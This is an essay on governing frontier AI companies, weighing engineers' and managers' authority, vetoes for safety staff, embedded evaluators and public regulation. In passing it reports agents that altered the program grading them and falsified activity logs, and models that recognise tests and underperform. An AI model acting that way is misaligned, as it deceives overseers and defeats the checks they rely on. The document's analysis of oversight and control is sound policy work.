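| When to release it | Managers, after engineers have named the tests it must pass first | Marketing and competition bear on the date, but a date can also cut testing short |
| Whether a test result shows a dangerous capability | Engineers | The answer takes technical knowledge, and public safety depends on it |
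| Whether a training environment may reach the internet | Engineers | A mistake lets the model act on strangers' computers |
| Whether the remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable | Neither group | Estimating the risk takes expertise, but accepting it for the public takes authority that neither group has |

A price becomes an engineering matter only in unusual cases, such as a discount for customers who switch off the monitoring that catches misuse. A release date becomes one when it doesn't leave enough time for the tests. If the tests take six weeks and the company has announced a launch in four, keeping that date means skipping a third of the testing, and managers may not make that decision. If engineers specify the tests in advance, managers can choose any date after the model has passed them, much as Thiokol's managers could have chosen any day warm enough to fly.

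Executives should have less say in interpreting test results, because the company often has a stake in the outcome. A finding that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold can commit the company to months of work on safeguards, so an executive who is free to reinterpret an ambiguous result has a strong incentive to call it harmless. Executives should still tell the engineers how much a false alarm would harm the company, since that affects how much evidence the engineers should require.

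The decision to give a model internet access during training is easy to overlook because nobody announces it. A training environment is the tasks and tools a model practices with, and an engineer may open a connection because one task involves a web page. Managers may welcome this, since realistic tasks can produce a more useful model, but the people at risk are outsiders who own the computers the model can reach. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributed incidents at his company partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments. Whoever decided how to filter them may not have thought of it as a decision about public safety.

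Read literally, the textbook's criteria also let engineers decide whether to accept a risk of catastrophe. A disaster that kills thousands of strangers affects far more than the organization's well-being, and engineering codes cover the question because they require engineers to protect the public. But the criteria assign every decision to either engineers or managers, so engineers get this one by default. They can estimate the risk better than anyone else in the company, but knowing how a model works doesn't give them the authority to accept that risk for people who will never hear of the decision.

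Expert estimates of the risk from AI are high and vary widely. In a 2022 survey described by Fortune (2026), the typical machine learning researcher gave AI a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work (its efforts to make models do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says experts are split between estimates of 2 to 20 percent and estimates of 90 percent or more. He argues that if engineers disagreed this much about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

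These figures cover the whole industry over many years, but a company decides about one release at a time. If the industry makes 100 releases, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Each decision could look acceptable to the person who made it without anyone having decided to accept the combined risk.

An engineer who thinks a release is too dangerous can still refuse to approve it without claiming to speak for the public, because refusing a risk on other people's behalf takes less authority than imposing one on them. The case for letting technical staff block a release is therefore much stronger than the case for letting anyone inside the company approve one.

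### A profession without an agreed minimum

Leaving a decision to engineers makes sense only if they have a standard to apply. In "Will Software Engineering Ever Be Engineering?" (2011), Davis answered that software engineering had become a profession, but one separate from engineering. Its members learn less about the physical world than engineers do. Their code of ethics, which the two main computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, adopted jointly, also requires them to "moderate" their own interests, and those of employers, clients and users, with regard to the public good. Davis notes that engineers have no such duty.

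Moderating interests sounds like the weighing that Davis attributes to managers, but the same code also sets a minimum in his sense, because it requires software engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe. Readers also disagreed with Davis in letters that appear under his name as *Software engineering is engineering* (2012). One said that anything he could do in code he could also do in hardware, even with gears and motors. Another quoted the code's principle that software engineers shall "act consistent with the public interest".

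Whoever is right, the codes would settle little in an AI company. On Davis's account, they bind people who claim to be engineers, but many of the people who build frontier models call themselves researchers and have never made that claim. The codes also don't specify how much help a model may give with a biological weapon before a member must refuse to release it. Lund had colleagues who agreed that one particular launch was too dangerous, whereas AI researchers' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten or more. Even researchers who all put safety first could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a release.

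### What the employees' letter shows

Davis's argument requires only that technical people generally act in line with a shared rule, whether or not they have read it. A July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", offers some evidence on whether AI researchers could do this. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints it in full. The signers warn that AI research may soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

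The letter had 1,134 signers at its launch on 28 July and more than 1,300 by September. According to a count that thezvi quotes, they included 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The share among technical staff was probably higher, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and would include people in sales and other non-technical jobs.

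Researchers at rival companies can therefore agree on a statement and publish it together, an option Thiokol's engineers did not have outside their own firm. The trap these researchers describe is the one in Davis's thought experiment, with companies in place of the lone engineer.

The letter is much weaker evidence that the signers would refuse dangerous work. None of them promised to turn down a task or to support a colleague who did. They asked for the means to slow down later, not to slow down now, which helps explain why so many could sign. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, so it did not set engineers against their bosses the way Mason's request did. Even so, 267 of the original signers withheld their names, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have feared trouble at work, though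 people have other reasons for staying anonymous.

Davis's rule also needs nearly universal support. Fewer than one employee in ten is willing to sign a letter that the company itself supports, so an employer could still easily replace an engineer who objected.

### How much a clean test result proves

Engineers should have the final say on a technical question only if their methods can answer it. Tests can show fairly firmly that an AI model is able to do something dangerous, such as break into a system, because testers can observe the model doing it. Tests are much worse at showing that a model is unable to do something dangerous, or that it will not do it.

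Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to have a dangerous capability or lack it, and their test detects the capability in 80 percent of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the capability is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17 percent. If models can sometimes recognize a test and underperform, so that it detects the capability in only 40 percent of the models that have it, the chance after a clean result rises to about 38 percent. The evaluators may have no way to tell which detection rate applies to their test.

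During the incidents at OpenAI between May and July, agents interfered with their own evaluation by altering the program that graded them and falsifying their activity logs. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, because what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter as Xerxes wrote that we can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

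Current evaluations therefore give stronger support to an engineer who rejects a model than to one who approves it. That fits the asymmetry in authority, but an engineer who demanded proof that a model was harmless would never approve one. She needs a rule, set before the tests, for how much evidence is enough to approve a model.

### Who counts as the engineer

Assigning decisions to either engineers or managers also assumes that a company has both and can tell them apart. Amodei began his career as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016, so he can both interpret an evaluation and set a price. Lund and Mason were also both engineers and managers. In each case, the remedy is to ask which standard governs the decision, whatever the job title of the person making it.

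Paying researchers partly in shares blurs the line between engineers and managers. AI companies commonly do this, and Anthropic has confidentially submitted draft papers for a public offering, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A safety researcher who owns shares gains when a release succeeds, which gives her some of a manager's reasons to approve it. The shares also give her a reason to prevent a scandal, but not to prevent harm that the company would never have to pay for. At NASA, a launch requires the consent of an engineer from outside the program. A safety researcher with shares is closer to the opposite position, because she has a financial stake in the release.

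Models now do some of the engineering. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this work, so the exact share is uncertain, but the rise is large.

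A model cannot take an engineer's place here, whether or not it counts as one. Lund had a duty to his colleagues to refuse because he had benefited from a practice they maintained, and people could hold him to that duty afterward. The person who supervises the model remains responsible, and her approval is only as reliable as the checking she had time to do.

Automation also weakens the convention that protects an engineer who refuses dangerous work, because her employer may be able to give the work to a model if no other engineer will do it. Companies could train models to decline such work, but much of their current guidance for models is about accepting control. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, for example, forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown. That rule is sensible for a machine, but it does not lead a model to object to a dangerous project, as an engineer might in order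 to stop it.

### A veto for safety staff

Despite these weaknesses, there is still a case for giving safety staff a veto over releases and risky training. Safety staff are likely to learn of a danger first, they need no special authority to refuse, and NASA's experience suggests that requiring consent protects people better than seeking advice.

The effect of a veto depends on how many people hold it. Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each recognizes a dangerous model 60 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10 percent of the time.

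| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 99% | 41% |
| Three objections are needed | 68% | 1% |

If one model in ten is dangerous, letting any single reviewer veto a release is better than majority rule whenever releasing a dangerous model is more than about 12 times as bad as holding back a safe one. A possible catastrophe is surely that bad, but majority rule would be enough for a model that might only embarrass the company. The 99 percent estimate for catching a dangerous model is too high, however, because reviewers in one company read the same test report, and all five will probably miss a danger that the test misses.

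The main objection to giving reviewers a veto is that the company hires, pays and can replace them, and there is no outside standard for judging its choice. A company could announce a veto and give it to people unlikely to use it. Staff who object can also leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A resignation may alert the public, but it removes one of the people most likely to have used a veto.

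Safety staff should still have the veto, because a wrong refusal usually causes a delay that the company can recover from. Allowing appeals to people outside the project, as NASA does, would limit the damage from a reviewer who objects to everything. Job security for reviewers would matter at least as much as the veto.

### An executive who decides and a record of who objected

A chief executive sees things that a safety team doesn't, such as what rivals are about to release, and if the executive alone signs off on a decision, it is clear who is responsible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest argument that the people who run AI companies can manage the danger. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He also argues that when job candidates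 choose a company for a responsible practice, its rivals adopt the practice too. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop building AI if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts more than argues that good choices make the risk small, and that he has to take this position because nothing else would justify his company's strategy. One need not doubt Amodei's sincerity to see the force of this. Mason told the Presidential Commission that he had considered only flight safety, and he may well have believed it.

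Recording dissent improves executive control. If an engineer's objection goes on file before the decision, the executive knows that any later inquiry will find his name next to the warning he rejected. But, as in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, the objection does not delay anything. The company also controls the record. Amodei similarly conceded about Anthropic's reports on its models, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes the line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* to show that a long report can still be incomplete.

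### Evaluators with a desk but no brake

Amodei's answer, in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", was to bring outsiders into the company. Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. According to a post by Amodei reproduced in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), they are to check that the company follows its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. They would have desks, badges, company computers, access to staff, and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk teams.

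They could also publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic may remove sensitive information, but Amodei accepts that it may not black out a finding merely because it is unfavorable, according to Infobae. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes a post in which Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

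This helps, especially with dangers that build up slowly. An evaluator inside OpenAI in May might have asked about the strange traffic that its engineers took for something minor. She would also have had no shares in the company and no manager to disappoint. Boisjoly's doubts stayed inside Thiokol and NASA until after the accident, but an embedded evaluator could have published them.

But she could not have stopped the launch. Amodei compared his plan with bank supervision, in which a regulator's staff work alongside the bank's, but bank supervisors can do more than write reports. Anthropic still decides whether to train or release a model, though the evaluators have gained access and can speak publicly. Publication may make an executive hesitate, but it may come too late if a model can do serious harm within days. The company also still judges which information counts as sensitive.

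### A supervisor, a named owner and two clocks

The October 2026 paper *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt an action while doing so can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that ability. By this definition, neither a warning nor an audit is control. Someone has control over an irreversible action only if they can stop it beforehand.

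They want every company that builds or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organization can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

They require an answer to contain a person's name, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything may say so, and they would prefer that admission to a description of a process. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, because frequent stops might come from either vigilant supervisors or careless work earlier on.

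Their first measure is to give every important decision a named owner. Before anyone acts, the company records who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether it can still undo the decision, and it adds the outcome later. The public sees a summary with the owner's name, but only a supervisor sees the objectors' names, so that a junior engineer can object safely. The record covers early choices as well as releases, including which training environments the company filtered and which incidents it classed as minor. Reviewers later judge how the owner decided, not the outcome, because people who fear blame for bad luck start refusing hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients.

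The second measure is a supervisor with the power to stop work. A team inside the company would be paid from a fund that all the laboratories contribute to and an independent body runs. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the top, someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop the company from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

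Under the "two clocks" proposal, the company would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. Suppose a company finishes a new generation every four months and one team needs six months to review each. After two years, the company has finished six generations and the team has reviewed three. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still take longer than a build, so the company would finish its second generation in month eight, two months before the review of the first was complete.

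Comparing the clocks is therefore not enough to decide when to stop, and Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim that it is. They want each company to state in advance which reviews it must complete and which open questions it must answer before the next step. They call whatever it leaves unsettled "review debt". Their proposal applies a minimum-first rule to knowledge, and it would have helped with the O-rings, since NASA kept flying for years with questions about the seals unanswered.

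These measures depend less on a profession than a professional veto does. A supervisor can enforce a rule that the company published in advance even if AI researchers share no professional code. The measures also cover decisions that nobody would have sent to an engineer for approval, and they record who approved a decision as well as who objected. Lund's case shows why it matters to name the people who approve. A single "no-go" is enough to hold a launch, as the paper points out, and Lund did say no, but his boss could ask him to change his answer and nobody had to record the request.

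The paper leaves the hardest matters for later. It asks companies only to publish for now. A supervisor with the power to order a stop would come afterward, first by contract and eventually by law. A contract binds only those who sign it, and a company facing a costly stop might withdraw. The stops would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed, so that none would have to go first alone. The paper does not settle what evidence should justify a stop or how long one should last, so it hands the question of acceptable risk to the supervisor without answering it.

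The paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues also offers little evidence that the measures work. It lists fifty older devices, from quarantine to the football referee, and finds that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted alone. Because the list leaves out single rules that led nowhere, it cannot show how often a small start grows into real control. Rosenbacke and colleagues call their examples illustrative, accept that none of the theories they cite shows that the measures will succeed, and disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review. One of their own cases counts against the measures. Switzerland's bank supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

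Publishing the answers is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and shows outsiders who can stop a model. A supervisor's power to stop a model would be stronger than an employee's veto if the company could not dismiss the supervisor. But she would depend on the company for information and probably for much of her expertise, as NASA depended on Boeing for its knowledge of Starliner.

### Risks that a company imposes on everyone

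A supervisor whose power comes from a contract between AI companies has no more right than an engineer to accept a danger on the public's behalf. Only a public authority can plausibly claim that right, because people can vote it out or take it to court. Some technical staff agree, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote in a comment on the July letter that democratic processes should set the pace of progress, and that the public first needs to know much more about training, internal use and safeguards.

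Governments may not want to make these decisions, or may make them badly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Elected officials don't necessarily know how to interpret an evaluation, and they can accept a risk that most experts consider reckless. They also represent only their own citizens, although the danger extends to people in other countries.

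The people with some claim to decide have also been passing the decision to one another. In July the employees asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Both requests were reasonable, since companies have the knowledge and governments have the authority, but neither gave anyone the power to stop a model.

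The objections to government control apply mainly to letting officials judge individual models. A legislature can decide how much danger a company may impose on the public without reading evaluations, and it can require that someone the company cannot dismiss have the power to enforce that limit. Amodei's November outline for a law goes partway toward this, with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Evaluators who got their authority from such a law could keep it even if the company no longer wanted them there. They could also cite a legal standard to support their findings, which neither Lund's engineers nor today's safety researchers could do.
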